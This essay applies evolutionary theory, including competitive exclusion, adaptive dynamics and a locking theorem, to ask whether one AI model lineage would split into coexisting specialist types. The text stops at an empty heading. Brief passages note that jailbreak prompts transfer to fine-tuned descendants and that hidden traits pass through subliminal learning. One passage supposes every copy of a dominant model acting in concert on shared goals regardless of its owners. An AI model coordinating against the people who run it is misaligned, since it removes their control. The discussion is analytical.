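# Would the Descendants of a Single AI Model Split into Coexisting Types?

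## What it would mean for one AI model to split into coexisting types

A base model is a trained AI model that people use to make other models, by training it further or altering it in some other way. The models they make are its descendants, and an ancestor together with all its descendants forms a lineage. Suppose one lineage has displaced every other, so that the systems that draft contracts, write software and answer the telephone at a clinic are all copies or modified descendants of a single model. Kenneth Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, similarly starts with a population of programs that all descend from one root program and multiply according to the computing power that humans grant them.

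Such a lineage could stay uniform, with each improved version replacing the previous one everywhere, or it could split into types that coexist for a long time because none can drive out the rest. Which happens depends on what the descendants inherit and what they compete for. The answer might also matter for politics. A world that runs on one model looks like a world with one centre of power, but it is less certain than it seems that a split would bring back several.

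### How a model gets descendants

Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the manual of the largest public site for sharing models, lists four ways to derive one model from another. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a narrower set of data or tasks. The child starts with all its parent's weights (the numbers that hold what a model has learned), and the further training changes them. An adapter is a small file of additional weights that a developer trains while leaving the base model unchanged. Quantization rounds the weights so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Merging combines the weights of several models, so the result has two or more parents and the family tree becomes a network.

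In all four cases weights pass from parent to child, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the open-model ecosystem, uses this as the test of descent. A model trained from scratch with the same architecture or code therefore does not count as a descendant, however similar it looks. Children inherit faults as well as abilities. Adversarial prompts optimized against a pretrained model work better on its fine-tuned children than prompts optimized against unrelated models, according to earlier work cited in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026). The resemblance fades with repeated fine-tuning, at least in tests on small image-recognition networks. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) reports that a similarity score for these networks fell with every round but stayed distinguishable from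 the score of unrelated models.

Evolution needs variation as well as inheritance. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Arend Hintze (2026) classifies the ways a language model can reproduce by what the offspring receives. Copying the weight file passes on everything exactly, so a population of pure copies cannot evolve. Copying the weights and then fine-tuning on text that varies from copy to copy would supply the variation, but Hintze did not test this method.

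Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student receives no weights from the teacher, so it is a descendant of the teacher's lineage only if its own weights came from that lineage, but it can still pick up the teacher's habits. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues trained a student on number sequences written by a teacher that preferred owls, and the student came to prefer owls too. The effect appeared only when teacher and student shared a base model. In a world with a single lineage, most pairs of models would meet that condition, at least loosely, so specialists trained on one another's outputs might keep acquiring one another's traits. That would work against a split, but how strongly is hard to guess because later work has found the effect brittle.

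A new prompt changes what a model does but not its weights, so copying the weights does not copy the prompt, although an operator can copy that too. A trait set by a prompt can also enter another model's weights through training. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) used prompts alone to give teacher models a favourite colour, animal or city, then trained students on the teachers' unrelated output without showing them the prompts. The students' preferences shifted, but often not to match the teacher's. A teacher prompted to favour emerald could raise its student's preference for green more than for emerald, and in 678 of 900 evaluations some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite.

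Biologists would call much of this Lamarckian, meaning that offspring inherit improvements their parents learned. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare it mathematically with Darwinian evolution, where inherited behaviour is fixed and selection only changes how common each behaviour is. In their model, Darwinian adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best-suited individuals start out rare, but with inherited learning the time doesn't depend on how rare they are at the start. For a lineage of AI models, this probably both helps and hinders a split into coexisting types, because a specialist can appear within one round of training, but a competitor can retrain just as quickly to do the specialist's job.

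### Competitive exclusion, and how descendants escape it

The ecologist Garrett Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, put the case against coexistence in four words: "Complete competitors cannot coexist." The conditions are that two populations do not interbreed, live in the same place and make their living in the same way, and that one multiplies even slightly faster. The slower one then dies out. Hardin's illustration is an odd bank with two depositors, which pays one of them 2 percent interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their joint funds reach two million dollars the bank takes one million away, from each in proportion to what they hold. The confiscation leaves the ratio of the two accounts, $A$ and $B$, as it was, so only the interest moves it. With interest paid once a year,

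$$\frac{A_t}{B_t}=\frac{A_0}{B_0}\left(\frac{1.0201}{1.02}\right)^t .$$

If the two depositors start with equal balances, the one earning the higher interest rate holds 99 percent of the money after about 47,000 years, and the process never reverses. For AI models, the cap on the joint account corresponds to a finite supply of computing power and paying customers. Hardin also quotes Darwin's remark that a new variety presses hardest on its closest relatives, because they live in nearly the same way. The remark applies to two models fine-tuned from the same parent, since they are very closely related.

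Hardin admitted that the principle is weaker as a prediction than it sounds. When two species do persist together, ecologists conclude that they must differ somehow and look for the difference, so no observation can refute the principle. The ecologist Simon Levin gave a more precise version, which Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues (2025) summarise in *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence*. In a large class of models, the number of species that coexist stably at equilibrium cannot exceed the number of limiting factors. A limiting factor is anything with an independent effect on growth, such as a nutrient, a predator or a season. For AI, the question becomes how many separate things limit the spread of a lineage's descendants.

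If there are several such things, the descendants of one winner can diversify. This happened in Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*, where two types from one ancestral strain coexisted for thousands of generations.

Two types can coexist the way lunch counters and dinner restaurants do in a small town. The town has twelve premises, and every day 400 people want lunch within ten minutes and 200 want a long dinner. Each demand supports a niche, the set of resources and conditions on which a type can maintain itself. A kitchen built for speed cooks poor dinners, and one built for good dinners is too slow at lunch. This is a trade-off, meaning that getting better at one thing makes a type worse at another. With eleven counters and one restaurant, each counter gets about 36 customers and the restaurant gets 200, so some counters become restaurants. With one counter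 and eleven restaurants, the counter gets 400 customers and each restaurant gets about 18, so some restaurants become counters. Ecologists call this negative frequency dependence: a type does better when it is rare and worse when it is common. It keeps the town near eight counters and four restaurants, with 50 customers each. The two types also pass the usual test of stable coexistence, mutual invasibility, because each can increase when it is rare and the other is common. The growth rate of the rare newcomer is its invasion fitness.

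Without the trade-off, someone could open an all-day kitchen that matches the counters for speed and the restaurants for quality. Alongside the eight counters and four restaurants, it would draw a ninth of the lunch crowd and a fifth of the dinner crowd, about 84 customers, while no other business would get more than 44. Others would copy it until all-day kitchens took over the town. Two separate demands are therefore not enough to keep two types of business going if one business can serve both equally well.

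The main difficulty for anyone who expects an AI lineage to split is that developers build large general models to serve many different demands at once. For microbes, Huang, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) state in *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs* that types with nearly the same combination of abilities cannot coexist, and that types with very different combinations can coexist only if one creates a niche for the other that it cannot fill itself. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes that national rules, languages and cultural norms could act as niches for AI, producing many locally adapted models on a shared architecture. The proposal is an argument from analogy. It identifies different demands, but one model that handles every language and follows each country's rules when prompted would meet them all.

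Mutual invasibility is also a flawed test. *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (2022) calls it neither necessary nor sufficient for coexistence, while Clark and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient. Much of the disagreement seems to be over what "coexistence" means. Clark and colleagues mean a strong kind, in which a community recovers from any starting point short of extinction. Some populations shrink below a minimum size but sustain themselves above it, so they can persist for a long time without being able to grow from rarity. A specialised model that needs a certain number of users to pay for its upkeep could behave that way.

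### Variants, stable types and separate powers

*Spanner* (2026), a paper on measuring how closely language models are related, reports that Hugging Face listed 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026. The count shows that variants are easy to make, but it isn't evidence that even a few types coexist. Keeping a file costs almost nothing, and a model stays on the list even when nobody runs it.

A type coexists stably with others if its share recovers after it loses most of its users, with the competition unchanged. A type that survives only because nobody has got round to replacing it would fail this test. Types can also exist side by side for a long time without being stable, just as Hardin's two depositors both have money for thousands of years while one of them is on the way to losing everything.

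Splitting into types is also different from splitting into independent centres of power. A hospital's surgeons and accountants differ in lasting ways and can't do each other's work, but they answer to the same board. In the same way, a model's descendants can split into more types without creating any new centre of power. Power can also be divided without a split into types, as when rival armies carry identical rifles or different owners run identical copies of a model.

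"One lineage has won" is ambiguous in this respect. It may mean that one model dominates the market while many companies, governments and individuals run their own copies, alter them and use them against each other. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a companion to Lo and Zhao's paper, measures an AI population in units of computing power and treats a lineage whose instances all act together as an extreme case. A lineage can fill the world's data centres without its members coordinating.

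Or it may mean that somebody or something controls all the copies. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the word singleton for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers would include preventing any internal or external threat to its supremacy and effectively controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. The opposite is multipolarity, in which several independent agencies hold comparable power.

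Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic". A democratic world republic would qualify, and a superintelligent machine acting as a singleton might deliberately increase the diversity inside its domain if that served its goals. A lineage under such control could therefore split into many stable types and remain a singleton. Bostrom also allows that a singleton could form without central command if all sufficiently advanced agents came to accept fundamentally the same values. So if every copy of the dominant model kept the same goals and acted on them in concert, whatever its owner wanted, separate ownership would do little to ensure multipolarity.

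### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical theory can give the exact conditions under which a single population should split, such as how severe a trade-off must be. Finding out whether AI models meet those conditions requires measurement. Some theories exclude coexistence by assumption. In Harris's model, for example, a program's fitness does not depend on which other programs are around, so no type can gain from being rare.

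Experiments with bacteria show that one ancestor can split into several types without anyone planning it, and researchers can mix those types in chosen proportions to see whether the rare one grows. But the trade-offs that Huang and colleagues describe come from the chemistry of the cell, such as the resources needed to make proteins, and a neural network may have no counterpart to them. Evolving programs and language-model agents are closer to the descendants of an AI model, but the experimenter writes the rules of selection and may build the niches in. Fine-tuning experiments can measure directly whether a specialist gets worse at other things. This gives evidence about the trade-off, perhaps the most doubtful part of the analogy, but doesn't show whether the specialist would survive in competition.

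Published model families, which show what developers actually make, only loosely parallel biological ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that models change quickly and in a particular direction between generations, so siblings tend to resemble each other more than they resemble their parent. The record is also incomplete. More than 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parentage, according to a measurement cited in *modelDNA* (2026), and companies that keep their weights private publish no family tree. There is even less data on power, because the arguments about it depend on who can copy, alter and switch off the models and on whether the models have goals of their own, which growth rates and download counts don't measure.

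## Theory: when a single evolving population splits in two

The town with lunch counters and dinner restaurants already had two types of business, but a lineage of AI models would begin with one type, and gradual change would have to turn it into two. Adaptive dynamics, a branch of mathematical biology that took shape in the 1990s, describes when this happens in populations that reproduce by copying, as bacteria do. *Adaptive Dynamics* (Metz, Geritz and colleagues, 1995) set out the field's central definitions.

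### Invasion fitness and the selection gradient

Suppose all members of a population share the same value $x$ of some trait and have multiplied until their surroundings can support no more of them, so their growth rate is zero. A newcomer appears with a slightly different value, $y$. While it is rare, it has almost no effect on its surroundings, so it lives under conditions created by the residents. Metz and colleagues define its invasion fitness, $f_x(y)$, as its long-run average rate of exponential growth under those conditions. The newcomer's line dies out if this rate is negative and can spread if it is positive, although bad luck may still end it while it has only a few members. A newcomer identical to the residents would also have a growth rate of zero, so $f_x(x)=0$.

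For a small difference between $x$ and $y$, the invasion fitness is close to a straight line:

$$f_x(y)\approx D(x)\,(y-x),\qquad D(x)=\left.\frac{\partial f_x(y)}{\partial y}\right|_{y=x}.$$

The slope $D(x)$ is the selection gradient. Where it is positive, only newcomers with a larger trait value can invade. They replace the residents instead of joining them, because the same straight line gives the old type a negative growth rate once the new type is common. The population's trait value therefore rises in small steps, or falls where $D(x)$ is negative, until it is close to a singular point, a value $x^*$ where the gradient is zero.

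What happens at $x^*$ depends on two properties, which *Evolutionarily singular strategies and the adaptive growth and branching of the evolutionary tree* (Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues, 1998) treats separately. Convergence stability means that small steps lead towards $x^*$ from both sides, so $D(x)$ must be positive just below $x^*$ and negative just above it. Evolutionary stability means that no neighbouring type can invade once the whole population is at $x^*$. This holds if $f_{x^*}(y)$ has its maximum at $y=x^*$, which requires a negative second derivative with respect to $y$.

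A point can have the first property without the second because the fitness landscape changes as the population moves. Residents compete hardest with whatever resembles them, so a population can move uphill at every step and still arrive at a fitness minimum. The same can happen to cafés that all move towards the busiest corner of a town. Each move was an improvement when the owner made it, but once every café is on the corner, the best place for the next one is a little way off in either direction.

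Close to such a point two types, $x_1$ and $x_2$, can each invade the other and so coexist. Metz and colleagues worked out how a third type $y$ would then fare:

$$f_{x_1,x_2}(y)\approx \tfrac{b}{2}\,(y-x_1)(y-x_2),\qquad b=\left.\frac{\partial^2 f_{x^*}(y)}{\partial y^2}\right|_{y=x^*}.$$

The curve is a parabola that crosses zero at both residents, since neither of them is growing. If $b$ is negative, only types between the two can invade, so the gap closes and the population becomes uniform again. If $b$ is positive, only types outside the pair can invade, and each successful invader replaces the resident nearest to it, which widens the gap. This widening is called evolutionary branching, and it doesn't require a barrier, a change in the environment or a planner.

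The derivation assumes that offspring are copies of their parent apart from occasional small changes, and that the population settles before the next change arrives. New AI models arrive much too quickly for the second assumption to hold. This probably matters little, since Geritz and colleagues got the same splits in simulations where new types often appeared before competition among the existing types had finished.

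### The standard case: two bell curves

Beak size in birds is the usual illustration, because it determines which seeds a bird can eat. Dieckmann and Doebeli (1999), in *On the Origin of Species by Sympatric Speciation*, describe the situation with two bell curves. One gives the carrying capacity $C(x)$, the number of birds with beak size $x$ that the seeds could support if no other birds were there. The other gives the strength of competition $a(d)$ between birds whose beaks differ by $d$:

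$$C(x)=C_0\,e^{-x^2/2K^2},\qquad a(d)=e^{-d^2/2A^2}.$$

$K$ is the width of the food supply and $A$ is the distance over which birds compete. A rare newcomer $y$ meets $C(x)$ residents, feels each of them at strength $a(y-x)$, and has a carrying capacity of its own, $C(y)$. If $r$ is the growth rate without competition, its invasion fitness is

$$f_x(y)=r\left[1-\frac{a(y-x)\,C(x)}{C(y)}\right]=r\left[1-\exp\!\left(\frac{y^2-x^2}{2K^2}-\frac{(y-x)^2}{2A^2}\right)\right].$$

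Differentiating with respect to $y$ and then setting $y=x$ gives $D(x)=-rx/K^2$. The gradient is positive below zero and negative above it, so the population always evolves to $x=0$, the beak size with the most food. The competition width $A$ plays no part in this. It matters only once the population has arrived, when

$$f_0(y)=r\left[1-\exp\!\left(\frac{y^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{K^2}-\frac{1}{A^2}\right)\right)\right].$$

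The second derivative at $y=0$ is $r\,(1/A^2-1/K^2)$. If $A$ is smaller than $K$, the derivative is positive, so every neighbour can invade and the population branches. If $A$ is larger than $K$, no neighbour can invade and the population remains a single type.

Dieckmann and Doebeli used $K=1$ and $A=0.4$, which give a newcomer at $y=0.2$ a carrying capacity 2 percent below that of the residents but about 12 percent less competition from them. Its growth rate is about $0.10r$, so it spreads. If competition is wider, with $A=1.5$, the same newcomer avoids less than 1 percent of the competition, which does not make up for its 2 percent lower carrying capacity. Its growth rate is $-0.011r$, so it dies out. In their simulation of the first case, with room for about 500 individuals, the population moved to zero and then split into two groups.

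Doebeli and Dieckmann (2000), in *Evolutionary Branching and Sympatric Speciation Caused by Different Types of Ecological Interactions*, repeated the analysis with an advantage for larger individuals. Individual size then settles above the size with the most food, but the condition for splitting is still $A<K$. After the split, the branch of larger individuals has fewer members, although each is the stronger competitor. This result depends on a competition curve that falls to nearly zero between very different types. A large AI model that can do everything a small one does would go on competing with it, so the result does not imply that a few large models will coexist with many small ones.

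Whether a population splits also depends on how its members mate. When Dieckmann and Doebeli let individuals mate at random, the population never split, whatever the values of $A$ and $K$, because matings between the two emerging groups kept producing intermediates. It split only when individuals came to prefer partners like themselves. Copying a weight file involves no mating, but merging two models is similar to it. If developers routinely merged coding models with legal models, they would keep producing models intermediate between the two.

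### Two markets for AI services

The same steps apply to AI models in an invented market where two kinds of work, coding and legal drafting, each bring in the same fixed revenue. A model with trait $x$, between 0 and 1, has skill $x^s$ at coding and $(1-x)^s$ at drafting. Every model does both kinds of work, the models share the revenue from each kind in proportion to their skill at it, and a type multiplies in proportion to its income.

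The exponent $s$ sets the curvature of the trade-off. A model halfway between the extremes has 25% of a full specialist's skill in each task when $s=2$, and 71% when $s=0.5$.

Take the income of a resident with trait $x$ as 1. A rare newcomer with trait $y$ then earns

$$W_x(y)=\frac12\left[\left(\frac{y}{x}\right)^s+\left(\frac{1-y}{1-x}\right)^s\right],$$

and it spreads if this is more than 1. Suppose that all residents are at 0.3, so they are better at drafting than at coding, and that $s=2$. A newcomer at 0.4 earns 1.26 and one at 0.2 earns 0.88, because the coding revenue goes to models that are poor at coding and a slightly better coder takes a large share of it. The gradient is

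$$\left.\frac{\partial W_x(y)}{\partial y}\right|_{y=x}=\frac{s\,(1-2x)}{2x(1-x)},$$

which is positive below one half and negative above it for every positive $s$. Evolution therefore leads to the even-handed generalist at $x=\tfrac12$ whether or not generalists are any good.

Among residents at one half, a newcomer earns

$$W_{1/2}(y)=\frac12\left[(2y)^s+(2(1-y))^s\right].$$

For $s=2$ and $y=0.6$ the newcomer earns $\tfrac12(1.44+0.64)=1.04$. It gains more in coding than it loses in drafting, and by symmetry a newcomer at 0.4 also earns 1.04, so the population splits. For $s=0.5$ and $y=0.6$ the newcomer earns 0.995 and the generalist stays. The second derivative of income at one half is $4s(s-1)$, so the threshold is $s=1$. At the threshold every newcomer earns the same as the residents. Geritz and colleagues rule out branching whenever a newcomer's fitness is a linear function of its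 trait, as it is here when $s=1$.

After the split with $s=2$, the two types move apart until one does only coding and the other only drafting. A generalist that reappeared would earn half as much as a specialist. If an accident cut the coders to a quarter of the population, each remaining coder would earn twice the average income and their numbers would recover. With $s=0.5$, a developer could set up a pair of specialists by hand, but the first generalist to appear would earn 41 percent more than either.

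So the curvature of the trade-off matters more than whether a trade-off exists. *Evolution of resource specialisation in competitive metacommunities* (Wickman, Diehl and Brännström, 2019) reaches a similar result for consumers of two resources in a uniform environment, but only if the resources are largely substitutable, meaning that more of one makes up for less of the other. Money from coding and money from drafting are substitutable, since either pays for computing power. Computing power and fresh training data might not be, if a lineage needs both to keep going. A type good at gathering data would then run short of computing power first, while its rival would run short of data first. Each would use up what the other lacked most, and whichever was more common would push the other out.

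Wickman and colleagues also simulated landscapes in which the supply of the two resources varied from place to place. Diversity was greatest when the trade-off was intermediate. When the trade-off strongly favoured specialisation, two opposite specialists took over everywhere and left no room for local types. National rules and languages might therefore support fewer kinds of AI model than their number suggests, even if specialisation brought large advantages.

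How many types appear also depends on how different the tasks are. Geritz and colleagues worked through a model in which the members of a population compete for a fixed number of places in each of several patches, much as the AI models above compete for fixed revenue. Each patch has its own best trait value, and survival falls off on either side of it along a bell curve of width $\sigma$. With three equal patches whose best values lie a distance $d$ apart, evolution produces

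- one generalist if $d/\sigma$ is below 1.22,
- two types if it is between 1.22 and 2.10,
- three types, one for each patch, if it is above 2.10.

The first threshold follows from the rule that the single type splits when the variance of the patches' best values exceeds $\sigma^2$. Like $A<K$ in the beak example, this condition means that demand must range more widely than one type can serve well. For AI models, $\sigma$ is the breadth of tasks over which one model stays nearly as good as a specialist, and developers spend a great deal of money to increase it.

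### Fixed prices and models that switch roles

The split in the two markets depends on rivals sharing a limited revenue. Suppose instead that customers pay each model a fixed price for every unit of skill, whoever else is selling. A model with trait $y$ now earns $w(y)=y^s+(1-y)^s$ in any company. If types grow in proportion to their income and share a fixed total of computing power, then

$$f_x(y)=\ln w(y)-\ln w(x)=-f_y(x).$$

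A newcomer and the residents cannot each invade the other, so one type wins. With $s=0.5$ the generalist wins because it earns 1.41 and a specialist earns 1. With $s=2$ the generalist earns only 0.5, so one of the two specialists wins. If coding earns 2 percent more than drafting, coders that start with the same computing power as drafters hold 99 percent of the total after 232 rounds of growth, in the same way as Hardin's better-paid depositor.

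*Frequency dependence 3.0* (Metz and Geritz, 2016) defines fitness as independent of frequency if all types can be ranked by which can invade which, and no pair in such a ranking can protect each other from extinction. Metz and Geritz add that this independence is exceedingly rare in realistic models. I expect it would be rare in AI markets too, because income depends on rivals even when there is a price list.

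If the number of coding jobs is limited, some coders will be idle even if the price doesn't fall, so coders still have to share the revenue. A shortage of computing power doesn't have this effect, because it slows every type equally and gives a rare type no advantage. A split therefore needs at least two of Levin's limiting factors, and Geritz and colleagues point out that both must depend on which types are common.

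Every model so far has faced the trade-off. Suppose a new one escapes it by taking on either role, but this flexibility lowers its skill in both tasks from 1 to $1-c$. Among pure specialists that each earn 1, it earns $2(1-c)$, which is more than 1 whenever $c$ is below one half. If it loses 5 percent of its skill, it earns 1.9. Once these switchers have taken over, a returning specialist would earn only 53 percent of what they earn, so specialists cannot come back, as in the all-day kitchen example.

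That calculation assumes the switcher can work in both markets at once without losing output in either. But a chip being used to write code can't be used to draft a contract at the same time. If chip capacity limits income, the switcher has to choose which market to work in. As long as the two markets pay equally, it earns $1-c$, and the specialists keep it out at any positive cost $c$.

A switcher can spread when demand varies. Suppose coding earns 20 percent more than usual by day and 20 percent less by night, and drafting does the reverse. A specialist still averages 1, but a rare switcher that always works in the busier market earns $1.2(1-c)$, which exceeds 1 if $c$ is below one sixth. With a cost of 5 percent, it earns 1.14 and spreads. As switchers multiply, however, they crowd the busier market and lower earnings there. Their share stops growing at about 16 percent of the population,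 where they earn the same as the specialists, and all three types persist.

The relevant comparison is therefore between a general model and a specialist that use the same amount of computing power. If a general model needs 5 percent more computing power to match the specialist's answers, its penalty for being able to switch roles is roughly 5 percent. When computing capacity is the limiting factor, that difference can be enough for the specialist to survive. A base model with several adapters is hard to classify, because its weights are specialised but the system as a whole switches roles.

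### What makes a split easier or harder

Østman, Lin and Adami (2014), in *Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes*, simulated 1,000 asexual organisms that lived on nine resources, with a penalty for being good at using many of them. With the highest penalty and scarce resources, an average of 8.85 types evolved, almost one for each resource. Without a penalty, about two lineages remained at the end of the ordinary runs, but only because chance removes equally good competitors slowly. In much longer runs without new mutations, one type replaced all the others.

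In these simulations, the average number of types fell from 8.85 to 1.4 with a population of 100, because chance then outweighs small differences in fitness. Henriques, Ito and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of evolving phenotype distributions on evolutionary diversification*, likewise cite earlier work in which small populations failed to branch. The population size of an AI lineage is unclear. A model may have millions of running copies, but if they all come from a handful of weight files, few members vary independently.

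Østman and colleagues also found that the average fell to 2.5 types when mutations could not remove an ability completely. Fine-tuned models start with all their parent's abilities, and a specialist that keeps most of them resembles these organisms more than those that split into nine types. How much a specialist loses has to be measured in both *E. coli* and AI models.

More abundant resources can hinder or promote splitting, depending on whether the population grows with the supply. Østman and colleagues held population size fixed in their main runs, so a larger supply reduced competition among organisms. When they raised the supply a hundredfold, the number of types at the highest cost fell from 8.85 to 1.2. In *Evolving life-history traits promote biodiversity via eco-evolutionary feedback mechanisms*, Chaparro-Pedraza and Bank (2025) model a population that grows with the supply and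 therefore competes harder. They derive a minimum productivity below which no split occurs.

Their model has two foods, whose best feeding traits lie a distance $D$ apart, and consumers with a niche of breadth $\tau$. The midpoint between those traits is a fitness minimum only if $D/\tau$ exceeds 2. Evolution leads there only if productivity is also high enough. Rearranging their formula shows that this requires a population at the midpoint to eat each food down to less than $(2\tau/D)^2$ of its untouched level, which is 44 percent when $D/\tau=3$. Otherwise so much food remains that the population adapts to one food and ignores the other. This could not happen in the AI market above, because the models always shared out the whole revenue, but it could in a young market with many unserved customers.

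#### More traits and larger steps

AI models differ in far more than one trait. According to earlier work that Henriques and colleagues cite, branching becomes more common as the number of traits grows, because interactions between traits tend to destabilise the points where evolution would otherwise stop. But more traits do not guarantee useful specialists. In their own simulations, individuals contributed to two shared goods with no trade-off between them, and the population could still split because some individuals contributed little and lived off the rest. Sometimes each branch supplied one good, and sometimes one branch supplied both while the other supplied neither. The outcome depended partly on the direction from which the population had approached the branching point.

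A trade-off may also be easier to avoid in a network with billions of weights than in a model that can vary only along a single line from drafting to coding. Counting the traits of AI models is therefore not enough to apply the biological result to them.

Branching also needs steps of some size, because the region around a singular point where two types can coexist shrinks as the steps get smaller and, as Geritz and colleagues show, vanishes when they are infinitely small. Dercole, Della Rossa and Landi (2016), in *The transition from evolutionary stability to branching*, found that near the threshold a large enough step can start branching while the single type is still stable against small steps. Restoring the earlier conditions does not then undo the split.

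In the three-patch model, three types can coexist once $d/\sigma$ reaches 1.93, but a population that evolves in small steps produces all three only once it reaches 2.10. A developer who fine-tuned a model directly for the middle patch could presumably fill it before that point. Deliberate fine-tuning may reach combinations of types that gradual evolution would miss, but it doesn't make a type last where the trade-off favours generalists. In the two-market example with $s=0.5$, a model that jumps from one half to pure coding earns only 0.71.

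#### General improvement

AI models also keep getting better at everything, which none of the calculations so far has included. Return to the two markets with $s=2$ and suppose that the population has just split into types at 0.45 and 0.55. One type then acquires an improvement that multiplies both its skills by $m$. When it has become common, the unimproved type can grow from rarity only if

$$\frac12\left[\left(\frac{0.45}{0.55}\right)^2+\left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^2\right]>m.$$

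The left side is 1.08, so an improvement of just over 8 percent eliminates the other type. If the types have moved apart to 0.4 and 0.6, the improvement has to be 35 percent. At 0.2 and 0.8, the improved type has to become eight times as good. Two complete specialists can't eliminate each other however large the improvement, because neither has any skill in the other's market.

Splits are therefore fragile at first and become more robust with time. Østman and colleagues traced one run mutation by mutation, and it fits this pattern. A very large improvement swept through the whole population early on, before any lasting split. Two lines later began to diverge, but one could still have outcompeted the other until a further mutation gave each its own advantage. If large general improvements arrive often, selective sweeps may eliminate each new pair of types before they have diverged enough for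 the split to last.

General improvement can also help start a split. When Chaparro-Pedraza and Bank held offspring size fixed, their population adapted to one food and stayed that way. When offspring size could evolve too, reproduction improved, the population grew denser and competition increased. The feeding trait then moved back towards the midpoint, and the population split. Better AI models might likewise fill an underserved market until its neglected part becomes worth serving.

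A sweep can remove a role or only the models that fill it, depending on how developers respond. They can fine-tune the improved base model for coding and for drafting, which gives both specialists the same factor $m$ and leaves the competition between them unchanged. The old specialists disappear, but two types of model remain. Bacteria cannot do this because a mutation that arises in one type does not easily transfer to the other.

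### The conditions for branching

For one lineage to split gradually into lasting specialists, these models together require the following:

- Descendants inherit most of their parent's traits, and developers do not keep merging the specialists back together.
- At least two limiting factors depend on which types are common, so that a rare type gains from being rare.
- Competition uses up enough of what each niche offers to draw the population towards the generalist position.
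- At that position, a small move in either direction pays. In the examples this means $A<K$ for the beaks, $D/\tau>2$ for the two foods and $s>1$ for the two markets.
- No general model matches the specialists across their tasks at the same computing cost.
- The population is large enough for selection to outweigh chance.
- The types move apart before a general improvement in one of them eliminates the other, or developers pass each improvement on to both.

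## Theory: models of descent and selection made for AI systems

Harris based his model on two ways that AI systems differ from what the theory of branching assumes. An AI system that designs its own successor can change far more in one step, and people decide whether that successor gets any computing power.

### A tree of self-designing programs

Each possible program is a point on an infinite tree that grows from a single root program. Program $n$ designs program $m$ with probability $Q_{mn}$. People can't set these probabilities, which depend on how program $n$ works, but they do set its fitness $f_n$, the amount of computing power that goes to its descendants. If $y_n(t)$ is the computing power devoted to program $n$ in generation $t$, then

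$$y_m(t+1)=\sum_n Q_{mn}\,f_n\,y_n(t).$$

A program runs for one generation, and then its successors replace it. It can design a copy of itself, but the copy counts as a new point on the tree. These rules do not guarantee that fitness rises. If every program designs a single successor that is slightly less fit than itself, fitness falls in every generation.

Present fitness can also be a poor predictor of which lineage will win. Suppose the root has fitness 2 and designs program A half the time and program B the other half, so both start with one unit of computing power. A has fitness 3, but all its later descendants have fitness 1.5. B has fitness 1, and all its later descendants have fitness 2.

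| Generations after A and B appear | A's lineage | B's lineage | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 6.75 | 4 | 37% |
| 4 | 10.1 | 8 | 44% |
| 5 | 15.2 | 16 | 51% |
| 21 | 9,976 | 1,048,576 | 99% |

A is three times as fit as B, but B designs better successors, and its lineage is ahead by the fifth generation. Harris measures this long-run success with the lineage exponent,

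$$g_n=\lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s},$$

where $Z_n(s)$ is the computing power that the lineage of program $n$ holds $s$ generations after starting with one unit. The exponent is 1.5 for A and 2 for B. A lineage whose exponent is higher than that of everything outside it eventually takes over the whole population.

Because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, the exponent is a geometric mean, and large swings in fitness lower it. A lineage whose fitness alternates between 3 and 0.5 has an average fitness of 1.75, but it grows by only 50% every two generations, so its exponent is 1.22. A lineage with a steady fitness of 1.3 would displace it.

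An exponent can't rise from parent to child, since the parent's lineage already includes everything the child's lineage will produce. Harris illustrates the consequence with a tree in which every program has one child fitter than itself and one less fit. The first step changes fitness by 1/2, the next by 1/4, then 1/8 and so on. The root has fitness 1 and exponent 2. A program reached by one improvement and one setback has fitness 1.25, which is higher than the root's, but its descendants can never get past 1.5. Its lineage dies out, as does every other except the unbroken run of improvements.

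### The locking theorem

Harris adds two assumptions to guarantee that fitness rises. The first is that no reachable program has a fitness above some finite limit, $f^*$. The second, which he calls $\eta$-locking, is that every program has a chance of at least $\eta$ of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only locked copies. He then proves that the population's average fitness tends to $f^*$ and that almost all computing power ends up on programs with fitness arbitrarily close to $f^*$.

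The proof compares the growth rates of two groups. If $f^*=2$ and $\eta=0.1$, the first group is all locked programs with a fitness above 1.9, and the second is every other program. The first group's descendants all stay in it, so it grows by a factor of more than 1.9 in each generation. The second group grows by a factor of at most 1.9. Its programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less can't exceed that rate. Its other programs are unlocked and multiply by up to 2, but at least a tenth of their offspring are locked copies that join the first group, which leaves a factor of at most 1.8. The first group therefore takes over, and the same argument works for any threshold between 1.9 and 2.

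The locking assumption is more plausible for AI models than it may seem, because they are easy to copy exactly. The boundedness assumption matters just as much. Harris shows that if fitness can grow without limit, each new and much fitter program can produce 10 percent locked copies, 1 percent better successors and 89 percent duds with zero fitness. Almost 89 percent of the population may then be duds in every generation. The duds would coexist with the fit programs, but only because the fit programs keep producing them by mistake.

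### Fitness that ignores the competition

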